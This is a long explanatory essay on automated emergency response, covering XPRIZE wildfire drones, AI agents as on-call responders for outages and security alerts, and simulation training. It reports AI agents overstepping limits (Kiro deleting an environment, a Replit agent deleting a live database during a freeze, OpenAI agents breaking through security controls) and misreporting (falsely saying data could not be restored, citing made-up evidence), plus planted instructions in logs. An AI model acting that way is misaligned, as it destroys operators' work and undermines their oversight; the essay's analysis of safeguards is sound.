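A camera on a tower can't detect a fire behind a hill or under thick trees until smoke rises into view, so Anduril added aircraft that watch from above. Dryad's sensors don't need a line of sight and can detect a fire before there are any flames, but the gas has to reach one of them, which makes it hard to cover so much land. Spread evenly over the whole area, Dryad's 170 sensors would have been about 2.4 km apart. Gas from a fire midway between four of them would have had to drift 1.7 km, which takes 14 minutes in a light breeze of 2 metres per second. Dryad may well have grouped its sensors where fires were more likely.

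AURA's cameras detect smoke at a distance, so the software also has to work out where the fire is. It uses ray casting, extending a line from the camera through the smoke in the image until it meets the ground on a map of terrain heights. The result is very sensitive to small errors. If a camera is 20 metres above flat ground and the fire is 5 km away, an error of a twentieth of a degree in the camera's tilt could put the estimated location anywhere from 4.1 to 6.4 km away. A second camera elsewhere helps a great deal, because the fire should be close to where the two lines cross. AURA then sends a drone to find the exact spot.

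Decoys such as barbecues made verification difficult because they give off heat, smoke and gas, just as a wildfire does. Adding another kind of sensor therefore helps less than independent information would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The system has to tell the two kinds of fire apart by their size, shape and surroundings.

Even with a perfect detector, the suppression drone has little time to reach the fire. If detection and verification take five minutes and the drone flies at 90 km/h, it can reach fires up to 7.5 km away in another five minutes, a circle of about 177 square kilometres. Covering 1,000 square kilometres would take at least six bases, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. The need for several bases may be one reason Anduril's software chooses the closest available drone.

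### What the teams achieved

Anduril missed its first two fires. With less than two of its eight hours left, the judges offered it the choice of withdrawing, demonstrating only its suppression drones, or trying a third fire. It chose to try a third fire. Mouallem reports that the company was struggling to reconcile what its various machines were detecting.

Dryad came closer to the full sequence. Its system detected and confirmed a fire within 12 minutes, ignored every decoy and sent a drone that aimed suppressant at the fire, according to Dryad Networks' *Dryad榮獲國際XPRIZE野火獎（XPRIZE Wildfire Award）自動野火偵測與滅火獎* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's press release. If confirmation took the full 12 minutes, the ten-minute limit had passed before the suppression drone could act. The company calls the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

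On 23 September, XPRIZE announced $4.55 million in awards, with $1.05 million going to five teams in the space track and $3.5 million to the three drone finalists. The Queenslander's *XPRIZE Wildfire Awards $4.55M to Innovators Advancing Wildfire Detection and Response* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, lists $1.2 million for Anduril in first place, $800,000 for Dryad in second and $500,000 for AURA in third. XPRIZE credited Anduril with linking cameras, sensors and drones in one software platform, and Dryad with automating the whole process from detection to suppression.

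Those three awards total only $2.5 million, the figure MyRadar (2026), a winner in the space track, gives in its version of the announcement. The other $1 million appears to be a bonus prize for accurate, precise and rapid detection. It seems to have gone to Anduril, since Mouallem puts the company's total at $2.2 million. This is surprising because Anduril missed at least two fires out of three, though its third attempt presumably went better than the first two.

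XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* had set the grand prize at $3.5 million, but nobody won it, and no team completed the whole task. In September, the judges awarded the three finalists a total of $3.5 million, coincidentally the same amount, for progress on parts of the task.

A perfect score would also have left a lot of doubt, because a system that catches only 37% of fires has about a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Ignoring decoys is weak evidence by itself, because a system that detects nothing would ignore them as well.

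### A narrower job than a commander's

The drones in Alaska had a simpler task than an experienced fire commander, who has to recognise which of many kinds of fire is burning and think of an action that suits it. The drones faced one kind of fire, at its earliest stage, and could respond in only one way. They had no trapped people to find, no crews to protect and no floor that might collapse. XPRIZE chose a remote site partly to reduce hazards on the ground, and wanted to test the systems there before moving closer to homes.

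The designers made most of the decision in advance by narrowing the job. The system only has to determine whether a fire is one it should put out, and exactly where the fire is. This makes it far easier to test than a system that commands a fire crew, because engineers can light many similar fires and count how many the system finds.

Narrowing the job also reduces the harm from mistakes. If the system wrongly targets a campfire, it wastes a flight and douses the campfire, although 100 litres falling from the air could injure someone underneath. If it misses a fire, that is no worse than having no drones, as long as people keep looking for fires and sending crews. The volunteers in Alaska provided that backup, but an agency that closed its lookout towers because it trusted the drones would lose it.

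Dividing the response into stages helps for the same reason. The first drone sent to a gas sensor's alarm only looks, so the designers can make the sensors very sensitive and accept many false alarms. A mistake becomes harmful only when another drone drops its load. In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest software, by contrast, the busy dispatcher had to check the alerts.

But the job is broader in ordinary use than it was in the trials. The drones' targets in the trials were controlled burns, which land managers also light to clear away dry fuel. XPRIZE itself says it wants people and "beneficial wildfire" to coexist safely. Camera images can't show whether somebody had permission to light a fire or wants it to keep burning. The system would need an up-to-date record of planned burns and of areas where fires may burn, and if somebody forgot to enter a burn, the drones would put it out.

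### Does the drone need to act alone?

Even with a ten-minute limit, a person can spend some time on approval without delaying the response. Suppose a drone takes five minutes to reach a fire. If it takes off as soon as the alarm sounds, a person has those five minutes to look at the thermal image and approve the drop. Approval delays the response only if it comes after the drone arrives, whereas the pilot of a diving fighter has no spare time to decide.

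The case for letting drones act alone is stronger when many fires start at once. A lightning storm can ignite dozens of fires in an afternoon, and the people checking images would then face a queue like the one Waymo's remote assistants faced in the San Francisco blackout. Drones may also be unable to send anyone a live picture, since Dryad Networks designed its sensor network to work deep in forests without mobile phone coverage.

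An agency could therefore let the drones take off by themselves everywhere and decide in advance what they should do if no answer has come by the time they arrive. In a remote forest during a dry summer, it would usually be better to drop the load, since a needless drop would do less harm than letting a fire spread. Near a campsite, the drone could circle and wait.

### Why ten minutes may be too slow in wind

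Small drones can carry only a limited load. Dryad Networks' chief executive, Carsten Brinkschulte, says they can put out a tiny new fire but are often powerless against one that is out of control. The ten-minute limit is a rough guess at how long a fire stays tiny, and wind can make it badly wrong.

Two hypothetical fires show how much wind matters to a drone carrying 100 litres. In calm air, a fire that spreads half a metre a minute in every direction covers about 79 square metres after ten minutes, so the drone has roughly 1.3 litres per square metre. A fire that wind drives forward at 20 metres a minute is 200 metres long after the same time. Assuming it is 60 metres wide, it covers about 9,400 square metres, and the drone has about 0.01 litres per square metre. Even if the drone attacks only the burning edge, which is about 440 metres long, it has less than a quarter of a litre per metre.

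Sending more drones doesn't solve this, because an agency would need about 120 of them at the second fire to match the coverage in the first case. Responding sooner helps much more. After two minutes, the windblown fire would be about 40 metres long and 12 metres wide, and four or five drones could give it the same coverage. But detection, verification and the flight would all have to fit within those two minutes.

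Strong wind also makes it harder to fly a small drone and to hit a target from it, so the systems may work best on calm days, when ground crews have the most time to respond. A drone would still be worth its cost if, on a calm morning, it put out an unnoticed fire that would have spread quickly when the wind rose in the afternoon. But many of the fires that destroy towns grow in high winds, so the ten-minute target is a poor guide to how well the drones would do against them.

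An agency could instead set the time limit according to the day's weather. It would also need a rule for when the drones should stop. A drone that finds a fire too large for its load should send the location to a crew and leave the airspace, in case a firefighting helicopter is coming. In the first hour of a big fire, an accurate location may help more than 100 litres of water.

### What fire agencies would need to see

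Fire agencies don't appear to have published conditions for letting drones put out fires unattended. Lori Moore-Merrell, a former head of the US Fire Administration, attended a demonstration day in Alaska and called the event "a genuine inflection point" in how people respond to wildfire. According to XPRIZE, she said that policy, procurement and operational standards must change along with the technology before agencies can use it widely.

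The trials suggest what some of those standards would have to cover. Wildfire Quest's capsule shows that aviation regulators will want to approve what a drone drops as well as how it flies. In Nenana, a university's uncrewed-aircraft centre managed the airspace. At a real wildfire, drones might share the airspace with air tankers and helicopters, so an agency would need a reliable way to ground the drones. It would also want somebody to visit each fire afterwards, because a fire that looks out from above can still be smouldering underground.

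Evidence on performance would have to come from tests much longer than eight hours. Over a whole fire season, an agency could record how many fires the system missed, how often it would have attacked something harmless, and how long it took in different winds. Missed fires would be the easiest to overlook, because nobody may learn of a fire that goes out by itself.

Agencies can adopt the detection stage first, and some customers already have. Dryad Networks says it has made more than 40,000 sensors and recently delivered 10,000 to France and over 7,000 to Italy. It plans pilot projects with its suppression drones in 2027 and hopes to sell them from 2028. Until then, agencies can respond to a sensor alarm by sending a fire crew, which can tell whether the smoke is coming from a barbecue.

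## AI agents as first responders to computer outages and intrusions

An alarm at an online business can have many causes. When payments start to fail, for example, the problem may be a bad update, a full disk or an intruder, and each needs a different repair. Many companies therefore keep an engineer on call day and night. Monitoring software pages the engineer, who has to work out whether the trouble is real, limit the damage, find the cause and decide whether to wake anyone else. Runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults, cover some of this work, but the rest depends on the engineer's knowledge of the system.

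Many alerts that page an on-call engineer turn out to need little action. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) describes an engineer who leaves dinner on a Saturday, opens four dashboards, concludes that nothing much is wrong and goes back to dinner. Tane thinks the page should go instead to an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it read a system's records and, if it has permission, run commands. Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

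### One outage, from alert to check

Suppose an alert goes off at 2:10 a.m. because the share of failed payments at an online shop has jumped from 0.2% to 9%. An agent first collects evidence. The error logs show that the failures began at 2:04 and all come from the payment service. The release history shows that a new version of that service began rolling out to the shop's servers at 2:02. The database also slowed down at about the same time.

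Either the new version or the database could be to blame. The agent can tell it's the new version because only half the servers have it so far, and payments are going through on the other half, which use the same database. The agent reinstalls the old version everywhere, which engineers call a rollback, and watches the failure rate. If the rate is back to 0.2% within five minutes, the agent closes the alert and leaves a record for the morning. If not, the diagnosis or the repair was wrong. The officer at the plastics factory used the same kind of check when he saw that the smoke stayed dark and concluded that his water wasn't reaching the fire.

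The final check can make a problem look fixed when it isn't. If a program gradually uses up a server's memory, a restart returns every chart to normal, but the trouble comes back a few hours later. An agent that learned from those charts would learn to treat restarting as an excellent repair, even though it leaves the cause in place.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how an engineer heard at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, a problem that would once have taken an hour's work. He asked the company's agent, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when a feature flag, a switch for new code, came on. Anthropic sells this agent, and the case involved the company's internal system for building and testing software, where a wrong diagnosis does much less harm than in a payment service.

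### Tane's proposal and Hochstein's objection

Companies set their alarms to ignore minor trouble so that they don't wake engineers too often. An agent's attention is less scarce, so Tane would have it investigate weak signals too, such as responses that have become 3% slower. The agent would receive results from thousands of automated checks. It would close false alarms and record its reasoning, test several explanations of each real fault at once, and repair what it could. It would page a person only for something "genuinely novel", and would include the evidence it had gathered.

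Tane is less clear about how much the agent may do without approval. In his diagram, a repair is either automatic or a pull request, a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects. But he also writes that a code change is the only valid output of an investigation, and that the engineer's job is to approve or reject it. If every repair needs approval, someone still has to wake up at 2:10 a.m., or the shop loses payments until morning. Agents can shorten outages at night much more if they are allowed to make some repairs alone.

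Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, assumes that agents will get this permission. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), he expects them to fix many faults. He worries about the complex fault that an agent can't handle and doesn't pass on to a person. The agent tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again. When people finally get involved, they have to untangle the original fault from the effects of the failed repairs, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

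Hochstein argues that a controller must be complex to handle many kinds of trouble, but that this complexity makes it harder for people to predict. He thinks better models will make this worse. His main example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents broke through security controls to pursue their goals. It would seem unreasonable for a colleague to do that to finish a job, and most people can predict that their colleagues won't, but they lack the same intuition about agents.

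This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't give an example of an outage that went this way. But invented figures show why it matters even if such outages are rare. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and engineers take an hour to fix each, or 6,000 minutes in total. Now suppose an agent responds first. It fixes 90 of the outages in 10 minutes each and passes nine to engineers after 10 minutes, who take another 50 minutes on each. Those 99 outages now total 1,440 minutes. The agent makes the last one worse, but total downtime still falls unless that outage lasts more than 76 hours.

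By that measure Tane's proposal is clearly better. But a business that can survive a hundred one-hour outages may not survive one that lasts three days, so the choice depends more on how bad the agent's worst failure can get than on how often it succeeds.

To prevent the worst failure, Tane relies on the agent to page someone when it meets something new, which works only if the agent recognises that the situation is new. A company can add a limit that doesn't depend on this. For example, it could let the agent try one repair and, if that hasn't worked after five minutes, have the agent undo it and page an engineer. This would prevent the long series of failed repairs that Hochstein fears, although the first repair could still do serious damage.

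Engineers may also be less ready for the hard cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the hardest work and less practice at it. *The Ironies of AI²* (Reed, 2026), a talk for reliability engineers, discusses such "ironies" in software incidents.

Tane suggests a cautious way to begin. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access to the monitoring data, and has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often people found something the agent missed. This is a sensible test of diagnosis on a routine alert, but it can't show how the agent would handle a rare fault or whether its repairs would work.

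### What companies let agents do

Automatic repair is older than language models. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, notes that a Facebook system has rebooted servers and fixed hardware problems for years. LeadDev also recommends automating repairs for simple faults, such as a full disk, with steps that engineers wrote in advance. Engineers can test each step, and the software doesn't invent new ones.

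Language-model agents usually start with fewer permissions. DevSecOps Talks' *AI SRE and the End of 3 AM On-Call* describes a "trust ladder" in which an agent first only investigates, then acts under supervision. LeadDev similarly advises starting agents with the same information as engineers but no permission to apply repairs.

In early December 2026, NeuBird AI introduced an agent that coordinates the response to an outage, as a human incident commander would, and brings people in when it needs their judgement. In an interview reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the company's president said that the agent can help roll out a security patch "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's policies and approvals. Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval must be a rule that the customer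 set beforehand. The speed is the vendor's own claim, and it doesn't show how often a patch breaks something.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business shows what can go wrong when permissions are too broad. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes the previous December, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said it affected only the service customers use to track their spending, in one region. The company blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

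An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a working environment to solve a smaller problem. If a company relies on that hesitation without building a similar check into its permissions, it loses the protection when it gives an agent the engineer's account.

### Repairs that people can undo

In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026). The guidance, as quoted in the newsletter of the company TinyFish, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

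Whether people can undo a repair depends on the details:

| Repair | Can people undo it? | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Add more servers | Yes | The cost |
| Roll back a release | Usually | Data that the old version can't read |
| Block a network address | Yes | Business from customers it shut out |
| Restart a server | No, but it soon runs again | Unsaved work and evidence in its memory |
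| Delete files to free disk space | Only from a backup | Anything newer than the backup |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Only from a backup | Evidence of what happened |

The rollback in the shop example could do harm if the new version had already changed how the database stores orders. The old version might then fail to read them, and the failure rate could rise from 9% to 100%. An agent therefore has to check what a release changed before rolling it back.

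Letting an agent decide for itself what people can undo is risky. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he managed to restore it. An agent could as easily make the opposite mistake and delete data because it wrongly believes a backup exists.

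Engineers can sort the possible repairs beforehand and block the dangerous ones. LeadDev gives the example of a rule that the AI must never delete a database. Separate software checks the agent's plan and blocks any plan that breaks the rule, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. A company that weighs the agent's mistakes against the loss from waiting can then accept a fairly high error rate for rollbacks but require approval for any deletion. It should also practise undoing repairs, because if a backup takes two days to restore, the shop stays closed for two days.

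### Telling an attack from a false alarm

Large organisations watch for intruders from a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts sort through alerts about suspicious activity. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, cites a survey of 1,450 specialists whose organisations received an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unprocessed. Antipov notes that Vectra AI, the security company that ran the survey, sells detection tools. But the backlog explains why SOCs want AI agents to investigate alerts.

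*SIR-Bench* (April 2026) tested one agent on 794 security cases and averaged the results over ten runs. The agent detected 97.1% of 475 real attacks, missing 14. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless cases and raised false alarms on the other 85. The paper estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless cases, but these figures don't come from the same cases. The agent was most likely to flag cases that looked like password guessing. It detected 99.3% of the real attacks of this type but correctly dismissed only 61.0% of the harmless cases.

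*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) benchmarked five common ways of having a language model reason about an alert when it had to retrieve the evidence itself. Missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete retrieval. Having the model review its conclusion in the same context could introduce new errors instead of correcting old ones.

The researchers then built a system that has to state an explicit thesis and evaluate it in a separate reasoning context. It also needs stronger evidence to close an alert. With the same model and alerts, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, so the procedure around the model can matter a great deal. The researchers still present the system as an aid to analysts, partly because an attacker may have tampered with the evidence.

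Antipov argues that if a network log never arrived, an agent can't tell whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, and it shouldn't treat the missing log as a sign of safety. Wrong clocks can also lead the agent to put events in the wrong order and build a convincing but false account of what happened.

Both benchmark results measure diagnosis. To test a repair, researchers have to let the agent change a running copy of the affected system, then check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. A high score for diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely carry out the response.

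*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations center, where it drafted verdicts and analysts made the decisions. On seven tickets, the assistant judged the activity malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one of these was a clear mistake by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their internet address. Some data-stealing programs also use this website. The alert included background material about one such program, which the assistant mistook for evidence about the computer.

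Some of the disagreement was about what "malicious" means. Analysts closed tickets as harmless when a defence had already blocked the traffic, although someone may well have been attempting an attack. On another ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in its tools' findings. A system that automatically blocked the address would have been acting on made-up evidence.

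### When to cut off a machine

An intruder who controls one computer can use it to reach others. Quickly isolating that computer from the network can keep the intrusion from spreading, and attackers are getting faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and target more organisations.

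CISA recommends naming people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) likewise describes CISA's alert as a call for advance authorisation. With that authorisation in place, nobody has to argue during an attack about whether they may shut down a server. However, a person still has to act, and may be asleep when the attack begins.

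False alarms are the main difficulty in letting an agent isolate machines by itself. Suppose an organisation gets 3,000 alerts a day, and 30 of them are real attacks. An agent as accurate as the one in *SIR-Bench* would flag about 29 of the attacks and 791 harmless alerts. If it isolated a machine for each flagged alert, it would cut off about 27 healthy machines for every compromised one.

The same agent could be very useful for sorting alerts. Organisations in the survey processed about 37% of their alerts, or 1,110 out of 3,000. The agent would leave only 820 for people to examine, including nearly all the attacks, but it would close about 2,180 without human review, and one of those would be a real attack.

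Whether an agent should isolate a machine automatically also depends on what the machine does. Suppose that needlessly cutting off an employee's laptop does 1 unit of harm, while leaving an intruder on it does 50. Isolating the laptop is then worthwhile if more than about 2% of such alerts are real. For a payment server, the harms might be 100 and 150, which raises the threshold to 40%. In the example above, 3.5% of flagged alerts were real, so the agent should isolate the laptop but call someone about the server.

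An organisation can only do this if it knows what each machine is for. Antipov warns that without a record of this, automatic protection may interrupt sales or cut off backups at the worst moment. The agent also needs a record of planned changes, because a new program that appears on ten servers at once may be an attack or an update that the administrators forgot to mention.

Antipov would let a machine investigate freely within limits set in advance, with much tighter restrictions on blocking systems or locking out staff. SOCs already use older software (SOAR) that links security tools and runs procedures people have approved. It may collect related events, send a suspicious file for analysis, and prompt staff to approve a block. An organisation may not need a language model for repetitive incidents.

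Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. Similarly, an attacker who learns what makes an agent isolate a server could take the server offline by imitating an intrusion, without breaking into it. Attackers can do this repeatedly, so the false alarm rate in an ordinary week may be a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

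A limit on how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour would reduce the damage it could do, and servers that the business can't run without could be exempt from isolation. But attackers may then concentrate on the exempt servers or use up the hourly limit with decoys. People would have to watch the exempt servers more closely and respond quickly once the agent reached its limit, when they might face a flood of requests like the one Waymo's staff faced in the blackout.

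### Did AI make analysts miss three times as many attacks?

Antipov's article opens by claiming that analysts who had been told by an AI that something was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without the AI. The numbers match a trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which is very probably the source. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing its product for sorting suspicious emails.

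The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. Another group of 52 had no help and saw the emails in random order. A third group had the sorted queue but no verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some mistakes. Each queue included one real attack with a false "safe" verdict attributed to the agent and a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email.

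Of the analysts who saw the AI's false verdict on the attack email, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages represent roughly 26 misses out of 56 and 9 out of 52.

The other four attacks in each queue change the picture considerably:

| Attacks missed | With the agent's verdicts | Without AI |
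|---|---|---|
| Four that the agent labelled correctly | 12% | 18% |
| One that the agent labelled safe | 46% | 17% |
| All five together | About 19% | About 18% |

The two groups therefore missed about the same share of attacks overall. The trial is still good evidence of automation bias, but the "three times" figure applies only to attacks that the agent got wrong. The analysts with AI also correctly cleared 86% of the emails that the agent rightly considered safe, compared with 65% for those without it.

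Bono concludes that people shouldn't recheck the emails the agent clears, because people mostly agree with its decisions. The product already closed these emails by itself at the time of the trial. Analysts working this way found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, mainly because they no longer had to review the harmless emails.

Bono's figures suggest that rechecking still helps somewhat. Even after seeing the false verdict, analysts caught the planted attack 54% of the time. If the agent misses one attack in five, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements, rechecking would raise the share of attacks caught from about 70% to 81%. About 12% of the emails employees reported were malicious. At that rate, analysts would have to recheck roughly 70 cleared emails to catch one extra attack, which would take a little over an hour at a minute per email. That may be worthwhile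 for a bank's payments department, but not for every mailbox in the company.

Another possibility is to have someone judge a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. In the trial, analysts who had no AI caught 83% of the same planted attacks. These checks would also measure how often the agent misses attacks, which an organisation can't learn from emails that nobody reopens.

Other evidence on AI help is more favourable. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found that analysts using a Dropzone AI product in simulated investigations were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. This average gain can coexist with the effect Bono found because the AI is right most of the time.

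Staff in security operations centers seem well aware of the danger of over-reliance. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked it above the risk of a model making things up, and only a minority would trust a language model to decide alone. Many were still keen to adopt the technology, citing competitive pressure. They also worried that attackers would target the model because it has privileged access to the systems it protects.

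### The October 2026 practices

An agent that repairs systems can also cause an incident. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document, which calls advanced AI "super intelligence", is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models.

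| Stage | What the practices cover |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and getting the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence, and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and informing the public |

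Much of the agencies' advice on preparation suits on-call agents. Organisations should give an agent only the access it needs, state the limits of its task clearly, and restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible. They should build ways to block or stop its activity quickly, plan responses to particular scenarios, and hold drills. The agencies also tell them to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agent involved in Amazon's outage had overly broad permissions, and engineers may be tempted to grant even more in an emergency.

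The practices fit Hochstein's scenario less well. They define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an agent stays within its permissions but makes an outage worse with a bad repair, that wouldn't normally count as a control incident.

The agencies also exclude an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker, because they count those actions as instructed. This exclusion matters for on-call agents because they read error messages and logs that outsiders can partly write. For example, a customer could type a command into the name field of an order form, and the agent might later read it in a log while looking for the cause of a failed payment. A company that adopts the practices for its on-call agents should therefore add failed repairs and planted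 instructions to its drills.

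## What simulation teaches and what only the field teaches

Drills let people practice for emergencies they may face once in a career, if ever. A drill is one kind of simulation-based experience, or practice in a model of the situation. Machines get this experience from trials inside a computer. Field experience comes from real incidents, with real consequences and feedback. People and machines often perform worse when they take a skill from simulation into the field, a loss called the transfer gap.

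### An hour's training for fire commanders

By 2015, British fire commanders were attending fewer real incidents, and fire services widely used simulated ones as a substitute. The psychologist Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, who also worked for the London Fire Brigade, had filmed commanders at 33 real incidents with helmet cameras. Like the American officers in Klein's interviews, the commanders tended to go straight from assessing the situation to acting, without visible planning. The footage doesn't depend on memory, but it can't show whether a commander was planning silently.

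A crew can't follow a plan that the commander hasn't shared. Acting on a single cue can also be dangerous. For example, a commander who hears that people are trapped may send a crew in at once, even though the smoke suggests that the fire is about to explode.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, tested a remedy that takes about an hour. Commanders watched a film of a water rescue in 11 clips and, after each clip, described what they would do next. Half followed current practice. The other half learned to ask themselves three questions before acting: why am I doing this, what do I expect to happen, and are the benefits worth the risks?

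The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents, each with ten scripted events, such as a parent shouting that a child was trapped. The first experiment used virtual reality, the second used real crews and fire engines on a training ground, and the third used an empty building that the researchers set on fire. In each pair of figures below, the first is for commanders who had learned the three questions and the second is for the others.

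| | Virtual reality | Training ground | Live burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Average number of times a commander anticipated what would happen next | 11.8 and 5.0 | 4.8 and 3.2 | 4.9 and 0.9 |
| Average time to respond to an unexpected event | 4.5 and 5.7 seconds | 1.8 and 2.6 seconds | 2.7 and 1.5 seconds |

In all three experiments, commanders who had learned the questions were significantly more likely to state a plan before acting. They also anticipated more, although on the training ground the difference could be due to chance.

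Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the questions didn't slow commanders down, since none of the differences in response time is statistically significant. But by a standard calculation, the live burn results are consistent with anything from a slightly faster response to one about 2.6 seconds slower, so they don't rule out a delay.

The simulations reproduced commanders' habit of acting without a stated plan, but not what they did after making one. At real incidents, commanders who had made a plan were about as likely to reassess the situation as to carry the plan out. In all three experiments, they mostly carried it out. This may be because a real fire changes more often than a script with ten events.

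### Does the training help at real fires?

Cohen-Hatton and Honey found that the training changed how commanders made decisions, but they don't know whether the decisions got better. They also tested the commanders soon after the training, so the effect may not last. Even so, Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* credits the research with changes in national guidance and training.

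Other studies have similar limits. *The Study of Alternative Fire Commanders' Training Program during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared Taiwanese commanders' scores before and after virtual-reality training, but people often do better on a second test even without training. In *Learning from feedback*, people who spent six days practising varied or difficult versions of a virtual search-and-shoot task outperformed a comparison group, but the final test took place in the same virtual world. *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* concludes that researchers still need to establish how well virtual reality works for training firefighters.

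The case for learning on the job is no better documented. A popular rule of thumb is that people should acquire 70% of their skills through work, but *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* notes that critics have found little evidence for it. A proper test would assign commanders to different training at random. Judges would then rate their decisions at real fires without knowing which training each commander had received. That could take years, because serious fires are rare.

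### Learning from an expert's choices

The commanders who watched the water rescue got no feedback on their answers. ShadowBox Training, which sells decision training based on Klein's work, uses scenarios that include feedback. Each scenario stops at several decision points, where the learner ranks a few options and writes down the reasons, then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why.

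The experts' reasons are especially useful. For example, they might pull the crew out because the house is very hot but strangely quiet, and the learner may have read both facts without connecting them. This method also works when nobody knows the right answer, but learners may pick up the experts' mistakes.

### The simulator flights after Flight 1549

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. About three and a half minutes later, the pilots landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

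Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. According to the NTSB's accident report, pilots recreated the flight in an Airbus simulator in France. When they turned towards an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 runs. But they knew what was about to happen and had already chosen a runway. The real crew first had to understand what had gone wrong and decide what to do. To allow for this, the pilot in one more run waited 35 seconds before turning, and didn't reach the runway.

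One run is weak evidence, but later calculations also suggest that the crew would have had to turn back within about 16 seconds. A computer could have turned sooner, but that doesn't clearly favour letting it act alone, because nearly half of the immediate turns failed, and a failed attempt could have ended in a crash in a crowded city. The captain called turning back an "irrevocable choice". The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators agreed with his decision to land on the river.

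The airline's simulator training had covered a much easier emergency. Its exercise for a double engine failure began at 25,000 feet, and the crew always restarted an engine, usually by 8,000 to 10,000 feet, so no crew had to land without power. The checklist also assumed a failure at high altitude, and the pilots of Flight 1549 ran out of time during the first of its three parts.

Some of the training did carry over. The first officer had just finished his training, so he knew at once which checklist to use. The captain credited the airline's teamwork training with helping the two of them coordinate when they had no time to discuss every decision.

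The investigators also used the simulator to check one of the aircraft's design assumptions. Airbus had certified it for landing on water at a descent angle of half a degree. In 11 of 12 valid runs, pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the real aircraft had descended at 3.4. In the other run, a test pilot used a special technique to land at a shallower angle.

### How a machine learns in simulation

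In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing a machine's next action based on what it senses. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The computer tries a policy in simulation, scores the result, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. It may repeat this millions of times.

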